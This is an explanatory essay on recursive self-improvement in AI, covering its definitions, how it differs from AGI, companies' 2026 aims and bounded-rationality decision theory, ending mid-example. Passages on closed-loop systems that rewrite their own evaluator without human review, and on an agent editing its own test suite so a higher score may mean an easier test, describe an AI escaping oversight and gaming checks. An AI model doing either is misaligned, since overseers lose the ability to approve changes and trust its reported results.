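# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it means, how it relates to AGI, and why bounded rationality matters

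## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which an AI system improves its own ability to make further improvements, either by changing itself or by building its successor. The idea is as old as AI research. Hall (2007) recalls in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was on the list of topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. For the next fifty years, every attempt to build a system that kept improving failed. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that RSI remained abstract and futuristic until recently, but is plausible now because current models are skilled at programming, mathematics and research. AI companies are starting to pursue it.

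Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the level of ability at which an AI system matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the process of recursive self-improvement requires AGI to start or is a way of reaching it.

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent whose time, computation and knowledge are too limited to find the best choice. Any real system that rewrites itself has these limits. It cannot try every possible rewrite, and testing even one takes computing time that it could use for something else. It has to judge on incomplete evidence whether a change is an improvement, and whether finding out is worth the computing time.

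### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's seed

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

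The argument starts from a machine that already outperforms every human at everything, but it doesn't specify how large each later improvement would be. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that explicitly states the missing premise that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Without that premise, the gains may shrink with each generation. If they halve each time, as in 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, their total never exceeds 20.

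Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an earlier stage, when the programmers are still better than the program at designing AI. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes a "seed AI", designed from the start to understand and modify itself. Self-modification covers any change a system makes to its own code, weights, goals or method of learning. The seed AI can use whatever intelligence it has, however little, in the next round of design. Yudkowsky did not think this process could start from nothing, and warned against relying on an unintelligent core to make itself intelligent.

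On this account, the process is recursive when its gains improve the improver itself. Yudkowsky distinguishes the improver from the content it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate because each piece of knowledge makes the next one easier to get, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed about the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content make the improver more intelligent. Yampolskiy describes the strong kind as a system that "gets better at getting better", which rules out some easy cases. For example, a program that buys more memory will run faster, but it will be no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

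(Programmers may find the word "recursive" confusing, since to them it means a function that calls itself. In RSI the function modifies itself, as *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out.)

One round of strong improvement is still not enough. Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) makes the point with a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. His total earnings after *t* years have gone from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, which is still a straight line. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding *y* would follow

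d*y*/d*t* = 0.8 × 0.05 × *y*, which gives *y* = 100,000 e^(0.04*t*).

That growth is exponential because the *y* on the right-hand side makes the rate of growth depend on how much is already there.

To tell a real feedback loop from a single bond, Yudkowsky also suggests increasing the accumulated stock from outside and checking whether the growth rate rises with it. A $10,000 windfall makes almost no long-run difference to someone who only ever buys $100 of bonds a year, but it makes a lasting difference to someone who invests half of any money they find.

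Readers disputed the test's result for chips. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, which might make progress in chips recursive. Yudkowsky guessed that giving the engineers computers ten years older or newer would shift the doubling time of Moore's law, then about eighteen months, by a month or so. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would multiply the pace by 64. One commenter answered that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware, while Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines could do it. Neither of them could run the experiment, which shows a weakness of the test. It is clear in principle but depends on a counterfactual that outsiders can only guess at.

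The economist Robin Hanson objected in the same discussion that a loop of factors, each encouraging the next, need not produce accelerating growth. Yudkowsky granted that a loop can stall, and expected most AIs not to take off. A system can therefore be recursively self-improving without causing an intelligence explosion, which is the further hypothesis that repeated self-improvement would speed up and soon leave human ability far behind.

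### What changes, and who approves it

By 2026 people were using "self-improvement" for much more than seed AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found researchers applying the term to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. To understand a claim of self-improvement, one has to know which system is the "self", what part of it changes, and who or what approves the change.

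The "self" that improves might be a single program, as in Yudkowsky's seed AI. It might be a language model plus its harness, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it an agent. Or it might be a company together with the models it builds and uses.

For what changes, Chen and colleagues have four categories:

- The system's behaviour in deployment. A model redrafts an answer, adjusts its weights to the query in front of it, or edits its own harness. A better draft is gone when the episode ends, whereas changes to the harness accumulate.
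- Its weights, through a training phase that runs on data or rewards the system produced itself.
- Its evaluator, which is whatever decides that one version is better than another: a proof checker, a test suite, a learned judge or a person.
- The research process, with AI proposing hypotheses, running experiments and discovering algorithms.

Their other axis is how changes are approved. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end is the closed loop, in which the system proposes, tests and adopts its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle. The closed-loop row has few papers in any column, but Chen and colleagues regard one of its cells as the most consequential in the whole grid, the one in which a system rewrites its own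 definition of "better" without human review.

The evaluator is a separate category because "better" has no meaning without one. Evaluation is also difficult in practice. Yampolskiy points out that versions of a single-task program are easy to compare by speed or error rate, but a general-purpose system may improve in one domain and get worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement.

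Chen and colleagues acknowledge some limitations of the grid. Both axes take the objective as given, so the grid doesn't distinguish a healthy loop from one that efficiently pursues a criterion that is no longer the right one. A single system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods appears as three separate entries. The survey also covers only what AI companies choose to publish, which probably leaves out the most advanced work.

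### Rival definitions

No agreed line separates ordinary AI development from RSI. How to tell the two apart is one of Krystal Jackson's starting points in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. Existing definitions differ mostly in how strict they are.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives one of the loosest definitions of RSI, "when AI systems help train their successors". Conitzer requires a chain in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a stricter definition in its essay *When AI builds itself*, where RSI means a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The essay describes a progression from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to today's agents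 that delegate hours of work to other agents, and then to "closing the loop", where models build and train models. Anthropic says it has not reached that last stage and does not regard it as inevitable.

In Anthropic's view, much of what still separates current AI from full RSI is the ability to choose which research problems and experiments are worth pursuing. But the essay also describes a future in which people keep that job and AI development still speeds up, with efficiency gains that compound. This would not be full RSI under Anthropic's definition, which depends on who does the work. It could still qualify under Yudkowsky's older test, which depends on whether the gains feed back, if better models raise the rate at which the company improves its models.

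A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates an "easy" sense of the term from a "hard" one. In the easy sense, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, so GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would qualify. In the hard sense, a system changes itself in some way other than adjusting the numerical values of its weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The post's example, which its author calls completely unrealistic, is a language model that swaps one kind of internal component for another without wrecking itself.

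Commenters on the post doubted that the division holds. One saw a continuum and placed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partway along it because it writes most of the code for its own improvements. Another could not see how a system creating a new version of itself differs from one creating a successor. The reply was that all of the old system's knowledge and goals must survive the change. The post also infers that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, meaning a new system with the wrong goals, but this follows only because its author defines hard RSI as keeping goals unchanged. A real system would have to check that its goals had survived, and that check may well be the hard part.

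Chen and colleagues draw a different main distinction, based on whether the standard of improvement can change. In bounded self-refinement, the evaluator stays the same and lies outside the system. Such improvement converges, and outsiders can measure it. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, without a fixed external reference point. This is the most useful of the definitions for asking how a system can determine whether it has improved. A system can use a fixed evaluator to judge this, though the judgment may be poor. If it rewrites the evaluator, it needs some reason to trust the new one.

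### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The answer depends largely on where one draws the boundary around the system, because something must generate the signal that guides each improvement, and something must be able to change that signal. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do both. A group of AI agents usually consists of many copies with the same training, so it lacks the variety that repeated improvement needs, and a sealed loop of such agents may behave like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. On this view, describing a system as improving itself can hide the people and outside checks that make the improvement happen.

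Yampolskiy had reached the same puzzle by a different route a decade earlier. If each generation replaces most of the source code, the "self" being improved cannot be the code. He suggested avoiding the problem by reading "RSI" as "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

One reply to Salvaggio is that the unit that improves can be a research organisation rather than a model. The organisation, made up of people, models, computers and test suites, builds a better model and then uses it to build the next one. Two existing accounts leave room for this. Chen and colleagues note that where AI does AI research, improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". Yampolskiy has a category of indirect RSI for mixed teams of people and AI, but he considers it a stretch to call this *self*-improvement because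 the scientists themselves don't change.

The "self" in recursive self-improvement can refer to an organisation that includes both people and a model. Evidence that such an organisation is speeding up doesn't show that its model could carry on without the people, and the speedup may have other causes, such as more money or more chips. Salvaggio's question about the signal also remains open, because someone in the organisation still has to judge which results are good.

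### Four cases

The table compares the definitions using examples. The "feedback" column shows whether each example meets Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's requirement that gains raise the ability to make more gains.

| Case | Feedback | Builds its successor autonomously | "Easy" RSI | "Hard" RSI | Open-ended RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No | No | No | No | No |
| A compiler that compiles itself | Once, then it stops | No | No | Nearly, if it were an AI | No |
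| Engineers using a coding model to build the next model | Depends on how much the model helps | Not yet | Partly | No | No, while people approve the changes |
| An agent that edits its own harness | If its edits improve its later edits | No | No | Arguably | Only if it also changes its evaluator |

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The weights improve, but the update rule stays as the engineers wrote it, so in Yudkowsky's terms gradient descent is a constant improver working on some content. A training run can still be one step in a recursive process if the resulting model helps to design the next run.

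An optimising compiler translates a program into machine code and makes the result faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can optimise its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustrative example, the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with the gains falling to zero after a few more. The gains stop because the faster compiler has no optimisations that the slower one lacked. Yudkowsky had already described such a program as a set of rigid routines that stop producing improvements once they have used every opportunity they can detect.

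The compiler comes close to meeting the hard definition because it produces a more efficient version of itself that does exactly the same job. It is not an AI, and it has no prospect of a second significant improvement, but the hard definition as worded in the LessWrong post does not require a second one. Keeping the same purpose and getting better at self-improvement are therefore separate requirements.

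The disputed case is engineers working with a coding model. Willison's definition already covers it, but Anthropic's does not, because people still choose the direction. One of the stages Yudkowsky laid out in 2002 fairly describes what Anthropic reports: the AI has taken over a significant part of the programmers' work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. *Sustained Strong Recursion* tests for a strong feedback loop by considering how much the pace of research would change if the engineers had last year's model, or next year's. If it would barely change, they are in the position of the Intel engineers with computers on their desks. If it would change a lot, the feedback loop is strong even though people are part of it. By Chen and colleagues' criterion, the loop is not closed as long as people approve the changes, even though a company rewrites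 its own evaluator whenever it changes its benchmarks, which happens all the time.

An agent can edit its own harness without changing the model's weights. It might rewrite its instructions, add a tool, or change how it stores what it has learned. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, partly because the harness is ordinary text and code that people can read. To count as recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, the edits have to make the agent better at editing. A new tool for searching past failures might do that, but a shortcut for one type of task would not. The unchanged model may also limit what a better harness can achieve.

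The kind of self-improvement depends on whether the agent can change its evaluator. If the agent runs each new harness against a test suite it cannot alter, this is bounded self-refinement, and an outsider can rerun the tests. If the agent can edit the test suite, a higher score might mean a better agent or an easier test, and the agent would need other evidence to tell which.

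## How recursive self-improvement differs from artificial general intelligence

AGI is a level of ability across many fields, while RSI is a process. Researchers can test a system for AGI by giving it a wide range of tasks and comparing its results with people's. Testing for RSI requires following a system through several versions to see whether the gains in one round made the next round more productive.

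Recursive self-improvement (RSI) and AGI can exist without each other. Suppose a company builds an AI that matches people at nearly every cognitive task, freezes its weights and uses it only to answer letters. That system is an AGI, but it never improves. Programmers can also set an agent that does only AI research to work on its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes RSI in this way, as pointing the research process at itself. Such an agent might be useless at law or medicine.

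Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two mathematically. Whether feedback in AI research amplifies itself depends on a ratio:

R = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if all of the help reached the next system. The fraction that does reach it after testing, review and training is χ, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. When R is below 1, the gain still feeds back into later cycles, but its effect fades.

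The model defines AGI separately, as a point on a scale of capability *x*. For illustration, Burtsev puts today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5 and the limit of the current research approach at 1, with difficulty rising as σ = 2/(1 − *x*). The loop amplifies itself only while the realised gain χ*a* exceeds σ. If the gain stays at 3, self-amplification stops at *x* = 1/3, well before AGI. If it stays at 5, self-amplification continues past AGI, to *x* = 0.6. If it stays at 1, the loop never amplifies itself, but ordinary research still eventually raises capability to AGI. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that self-amplification can stop before AGI or continue past it, and that AI can reach AGI without self-amplification.

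This is also why AGI and recursive self-improvement need different tests. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more chips or more staff speed up progress without changing R, and a loop that has just passed R = 1 may grow too slowly for anyone to notice. A steep rise in benchmark scores could therefore mean that AGI is closer without being evidence of self-amplification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and that a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

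Researchers have nevertheless argued for at least four different connections between AGI and RSI.

### AGI comes first

Read with AGI in mind, Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* implies that people will first build a general machine, which can then take over the design of better ones because designing machines is one of the things it can do. Good had already described this sequence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, but thought it unlikely.

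Good's argument implies that general ability is sufficient for recursive self-improvement, but not that it is necessary. The claim that AGI must come first therefore needs the premise that nothing less general could do the design work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends a version of Good's argument but does not accept that premise. He notes that a system far below human level could start the same process if it could design a significantly better system, although he finds it unclear whether any such system would exist.

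Whether AGI is sufficient for recursive self-improvement depends on what "general" means. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot design an AI system, so an AGI in this sense could lack the one skill Good's argument relies on. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, but AI research would have to be one of those tasks for Good's argument to apply.

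If AGI has to come before recursive self-improvement, AI should contribute little to its own improvement until it is broadly as able as people, and much more afterwards. Sustained self-improvement by a system with obvious gaps in its abilities would be evidence against that order. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form of self-improvement is plausibly happening already, with models creating or selecting better training data for the next generation. This is some evidence against a strict order, but it falls far short of the explosive progress Good had in mind.

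### RSI is the route to AGI

The opposite view is that a small system can become general by improving itself. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) relied on a seed AI that would enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. In the popular version, as in LessWrong's *Seed AI*, the program starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites itself many times to reach human level. This claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's own by 2002, when he expected true recursive self-improvement only after the AI had considerable general intelligence.

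In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) reach a similar view by starting from an engineering problem. A machine working in a complex, changing environment needs more knowledge than programmers can write by hand, so it must learn most of it itself. They propose starting the machine with a small seed of general instructions and letting it inspect and rewrite its own structure as it learns. Their stated goal is to achieve bounded recursive self-improvement and generality together.

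The machine's self-improvement is bounded partly because its designers forbid it to rewrite some components, such as those that manage its motivations, and partly because its computing power, time and knowledge are limited. Nivel and colleagues adopt the AI researcher Pei Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), that an intelligent system always has less of both than its tasks require. They therefore expect the machine to do its best, but don't expect optimal behaviour.

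If this view is right, the system should gain broad ability by changing itself, with new skills helping it learn others in unfamiliar fields. It would count against the view if seed systems stopped improving while still narrow, or if general ability arrived by some other means.

Attempts at self-improving AI mostly stalled before 2007. According to Hall, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thought this went too far, because only particular machines had failed. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it went on to produce multicellular life.

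Helen Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the original ChatGPT of 2022 to have been "general" in a way that earlier systems were not. It came from training a large model on a great deal of text, not from a seed system improving itself. This is good evidence that a system can become broad without RSI. It leaves a weaker version of the position, that a system that is already broad might use RSI to gain the abilities it lacks.

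### RSI needs only skill at AI research

If RSI only requires an AI to be good at making better AI, it could begin while the system is still poor at much else. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that AI does not have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them". His claim is about AI's effect on the world. A reply on LessWrong, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, applies it to RSI, arguing that an AI does not need to be better at everything before it can improve all of its own abilities.

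Chalmers had worked out the logic without using the notion of intelligence at all. Take some capacity *G*, such as programming ability. Suppose people can build a system with δ times their own *G*, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that any proportional increase in *G* brings at least the same proportional increase in the *G* of the best system one can build. After *n* generations,

*G*ₙ ≥ δⁿ *G*₀.

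A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if δ is 1.1 and seven if δ is 2. The argument requires only that the systems have *G*, so they need not be general. But it depends heavily on the second assumption, the same premise of proportionate gains that Good's argument relies on.

If this position is right, AI research will speed up while the models doing it remain visibly weak at other kinds of work. If the feedback kept stalling because the models lacked some ability outside AI research, that would be evidence against the position.

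How much recursive self-improvement differs from AGI depends on which abilities AI research requires. In a survey of 18 Anthropic engineers, reported in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), five believed that the company's Mythos model could soon replace a mid-level engineer, given a better harness. The company reported that the model's weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, exercising taste, and verifying work. Other kinds of work also require these abilities. If a machine needs all of them to do AI research alone, one that can do so may be close to AGI.

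But the AI need not work alone. In Burtsev's model, the fraction χ can be high even when people do much of the work, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. RSI could therefore quite plausibly begin before AGI in an organisation of people and AI, though it is less plausible that RSI *without people* would begin long before AGI.

### AGI need not bring RSI

Hall distinguishes the ability to build an AI equal to oneself from the ability to build a better one, which Good's argument tends to treat as the same. If people can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal, then that AI can build another equal, and so can the next. This doesn't imply that any of them can build something better. Hall uses "universality" for the level, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself without limit, and human intelligence might fall just short of it.

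He also separates universality from speed. At the rate of Moore's law, the same human-level software would run about 1,000 times faster after ten years and could take a college course in ten minutes. Such a machine would be extremely useful and could easily seem more intelligent, but it might still have the same limits on what it could ever understand.

One argument for such limits comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People also learn quickly when young and then level off. Another argument is that any efficient learner has built-in assumptions about what to look for, and stronger assumptions speed up learning but narrow its range.

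Hall found the other side more convincing, mainly because of how science works. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may get stuck in the ideas of the day, but the scientific community gets past these limits. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build a community of such machines. He concluded that improvement without limit is possible, but that it needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower.

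He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI, but by 2026 programming was one of the things AI did best. This makes a long period when AIs can do most human jobs but can't work on AI less likely. It doesn't affect the logical point that building an equal is different from improving without limit.

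AGI might fail to lead to runaway improvement for other reasons. Chalmers lists diminishing returns among the obstacles, but thinks the most likely ones are motivational, since people or the systems themselves might decide not to build better systems. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that Chalmers and other defenders of the hypothesis have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. These objections seem to merit more weight than the chain of equals, because engineers can copy a human-level AI as many times as their computers allow, and so assemble the community that Hall asked for.

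On this position, adding AGIs to a research team would help the way hiring more people does, but the gains would not compound. Evidence for the opposing view would be several generations of AI, built mostly by AI, that each raise research productivity by at least as much as the one before, with computing power held fixed. Progress beyond AGI would not by itself settle the question. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* holds that an AGI may reach mild superintelligence without RSI, and Genewein and colleagues list three other routes: scaling up, new approaches to AI, and large groups of AIs working together.

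### Does skill at AI research carry over?

An AI that improved only at AI research would matter much less than one whose other abilities also improved. As a separate condition, Chalmers requires some capacity *H* that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to rise when the self-amplifying capacity *G* rises far enough. He calls a failure of this link a "correlation obstacle" and regards the strength of the link as an open question.

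Results so far are mostly narrow. *ReSI* (2026), which applies a self-improvement loop to AI safety, notes that existing systems mainly improve performance on coding and research tasks. This focus may partly reflect what their builders chose to measure. There is also reason to expect trade-offs. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that cognitive abilities can be in tension with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners.

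A company racing towards RSI may deliberately leave some abilities less developed, at least for a while. Pachocki says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but does not prioritize this because RSI and automated alignment work seem more urgent.

Chalmers answers the worry about narrowness by arguing that the AI researcher need not possess *H* itself, as long as it can build systems that do. Programmers have written chess programs that beat them, for example. But a chess game has a clear result, whereas an AI building a wise adviser would need some way to tell that one adviser was wiser than another. Pachocki reports that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Skill at AI research will probably carry over best to fields with a good way to evaluate results, and worst to fields where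 people disagree about what counts as better.

### Uneven abilities and the single threshold

Asking whether recursive self-improvement or AGI comes first assumes that AGI arrives at a definite moment. This was a reasonable simplification when AI was far from human level at everything. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a point from a distance but is spread over a wide area up close. The definitions she collects include systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, systems that acquire new skills efficiently, and systems with every human cognitive capability. If AI's abilities had risen evenly, it might have met all of these definitions at about the same time. Because its abilities are so uneven, the dates could be many years apart. By early 2026, some serious people were saying that AGI had already arrived, while others put it a decade or more away.

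Better tests would help only a little. Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it is hard to know whether a test measures what people care about. Even a perfect set of tests would only show a system's strengths and weaknesses, and somebody would still have to decide which weaknesses disqualify it from counting as AGI.

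The four positions are easier to compare when one replaces "AGI" with a particular ability. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether RSI will come before AGI, but evidence could settle whether AI research will be fully automated before AI is as adaptable as people.

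RSI has no single threshold either. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes three milestones for AI research. "Adequacy" means AI can continue doing research after all the people leave, though perhaps slowly and badly. "Parity" means an AI-only team does as well as a human-only team. "Supremacy" means an AI-only team does better than people and AI working together. Cotra thought adequacy was close and might already have been reached, was less sure about parity, and expected supremacy within a year of parity. These milestones measure how well AI can do research without people, so reaching them would not show whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

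### RSI as a stated aim in 2026

In 2026 companies began to name RSI as a goal in its own right. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*, published in May, counted two start-ups with "recursive" or "recursion" in their names and many more that mentioned RSI in their plans. One of the two, Recursive Superintelligence, launched that month with RSI as its explicit aim. Its founder, the AI researcher Richard Socher, wants to automate the whole research process, from having ideas to carrying them out and validating them. In June the education company DeepLearning.AI published its own *RSI Is the New AGI*, which reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI had set up an RSI Lab and that OpenAI saw "early signs" of RSI in its systems.

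OpenAI still uses both terms, but it now treats RSI as a research strategy and AGI as something closer to a product. Pachocki wrote in September that the company focuses its research on RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He presents giving everyone "a personal AGI" as a separate aim from building an automated AI researcher. He also says he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, and he favours slowing down where safety requires it. According to the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the company admits that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

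Critics complained that the new term, RSI, was as hard to define as the old one, AGI. They have a point, because companies use it for conflicting aims. Socher wants a process that runs without people, while OpenAI's Pachocki wants to find ways to keep people involved. Toner told TechCrunch that, on the classic definition, RSI means "no humans needed", and by that standard OpenAI would be trying to avoid full RSI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called RSI a continuum on which everyone was making progress, but said no one had reached what people usually mean by the term.

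Others suspected that the label was being stretched for commercial reasons. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account of its progress, along with a lot of sincere belief. The article also distinguishes agents that carry out engineers' requests from agents that manage the entire effort, and considers the second kind a long way off. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. These reactions were based on evidence from mid-2026. By September, Pachocki had a "strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that the pace of progress could continue into RSI.

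Still, the two terms are vague in different ways, and RSI's vagueness is easier to fix. Defining "AGI" precisely requires agreement on which human abilities matter and how well a system must perform them. A company can make an RSI claim precise without deciding whether its system is generally intelligent. It can measure and report what its AI does, where people still intervene, and how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires some of this information from anyone describing autonomous RSI, namely how much humans are involved and where.

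## Decision theory for agents with limited time and knowledge

A company can measure how much a new model speeds up its research once its researchers are using it. Whoever approves a change, whether a person or the system itself, has to decide before those results are in. Decision theory studies such choices. Its standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

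Following this rule takes effort, which the rule doesn't account for. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the bettor already knows, so a perfectly rational bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking. He suspected this would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

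A self-improving system is in much the same position as the bettor. A rewritten program's code and inputs determine what it will do, but working that out could take longer than the system has left to run.

### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon set out to describe rational choice for agents with the information and computing power that people and animals actually have. He treated limits on computation as part of the decision problem, like the limit that an animal's top speed puts on where it can go.

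Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches this price, without working out whether a better one would come later. Simon later named this satisficing. The threshold, here $15,000, is the agent's aspiration level, which rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

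Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

An AI system could choose rewrites in this way, adopting the first one that raises its score on a set of tests by 5% and lowering the requirement to 3% if many attempts failed. The right threshold is hard to choose. In an appendix, Simon shows that the best acceptance price for the house on any given day equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting and choosing well afterwards. But to calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts it.

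Simon's central argument is that an agent generally doesn't know what resources it would need to find more options. If it did, one could calculate exactly how long it should keep searching. Satisficing is therefore more than optimisation that accounts for the resources used in searching.

He also separated the question of how an agent should act within its limits from that of how it could increase its capabilities. A self-improving system has to answer both at once, because improving itself takes time away from its work.

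*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) treats satisficing as useful for describing real decision-makers, but not as a general method for designing one. For some problems a designer can calculate the best aspiration level, but the rest of the agent's design stays fixed. That is a serious limitation for studying self-improvement, because a self-improving system changes its own design.

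### Counting the cost of thinking

I. J. Good, who had predicted the intelligence explosion in 1965, distinguished ordinary expected-utility maximisation, or type I rationality, from type II rationality, which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess program would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it can find before its time runs out. Russell and Subramanian point out that the program would usually play the same move as a perfect player, but partly by accident, because with more time it might have chosen a different move.

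To be rational in this sense, an agent needs metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action that the agent can choose or decline. A computation doesn't change the outside world directly. It matters only because it takes time and may lead the agent to act differently. The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality minus the cost:

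VOC(*c*) = E[max *U*(*a* | *r*)] − max *U*(*a*) − cost(*c*)

Here *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* given what the agent knows now, and *U*(*a* | *r*) is its expected utility once computation *c* has produced the result *r*. Each "max" picks the best available action, and E averages over the results the agent considers possible. The formula takes the value of choosing after the computation, then subtracts the value of choosing immediately and the cost of the computation. An agent should run the computation if the answer is above zero.

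*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* is another source of this idea, besides *Principles of Metareasoning*. It defines an "expected value of computation" and applies it to high-stakes medical decisions, where a program has to choose how long to reason before it acts.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons to skip a computation: the time it takes may outweigh the gain, or it may be unable to make any difference. The second reason applies, for example, when a system would adopt a rewrite whatever its tests showed. The tests then have no value for that decision, however much the system learns from them.

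### When a test of a rewrite pays

Suppose a system has 100 hours left to run and produces 10 units of useful output an hour, or 1,000 units in all. It has found a possible rewrite of itself. There is a 0.3 chance that the rewrite would raise its output by 20%, and a 0.7 chance that it would lower it by 10%. If the system adopts the rewrite blind, the average change in output is

0.3 × 20% − 0.7 × 10% = −1%.

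It can expect 990 units, so it does better to stay as it is.

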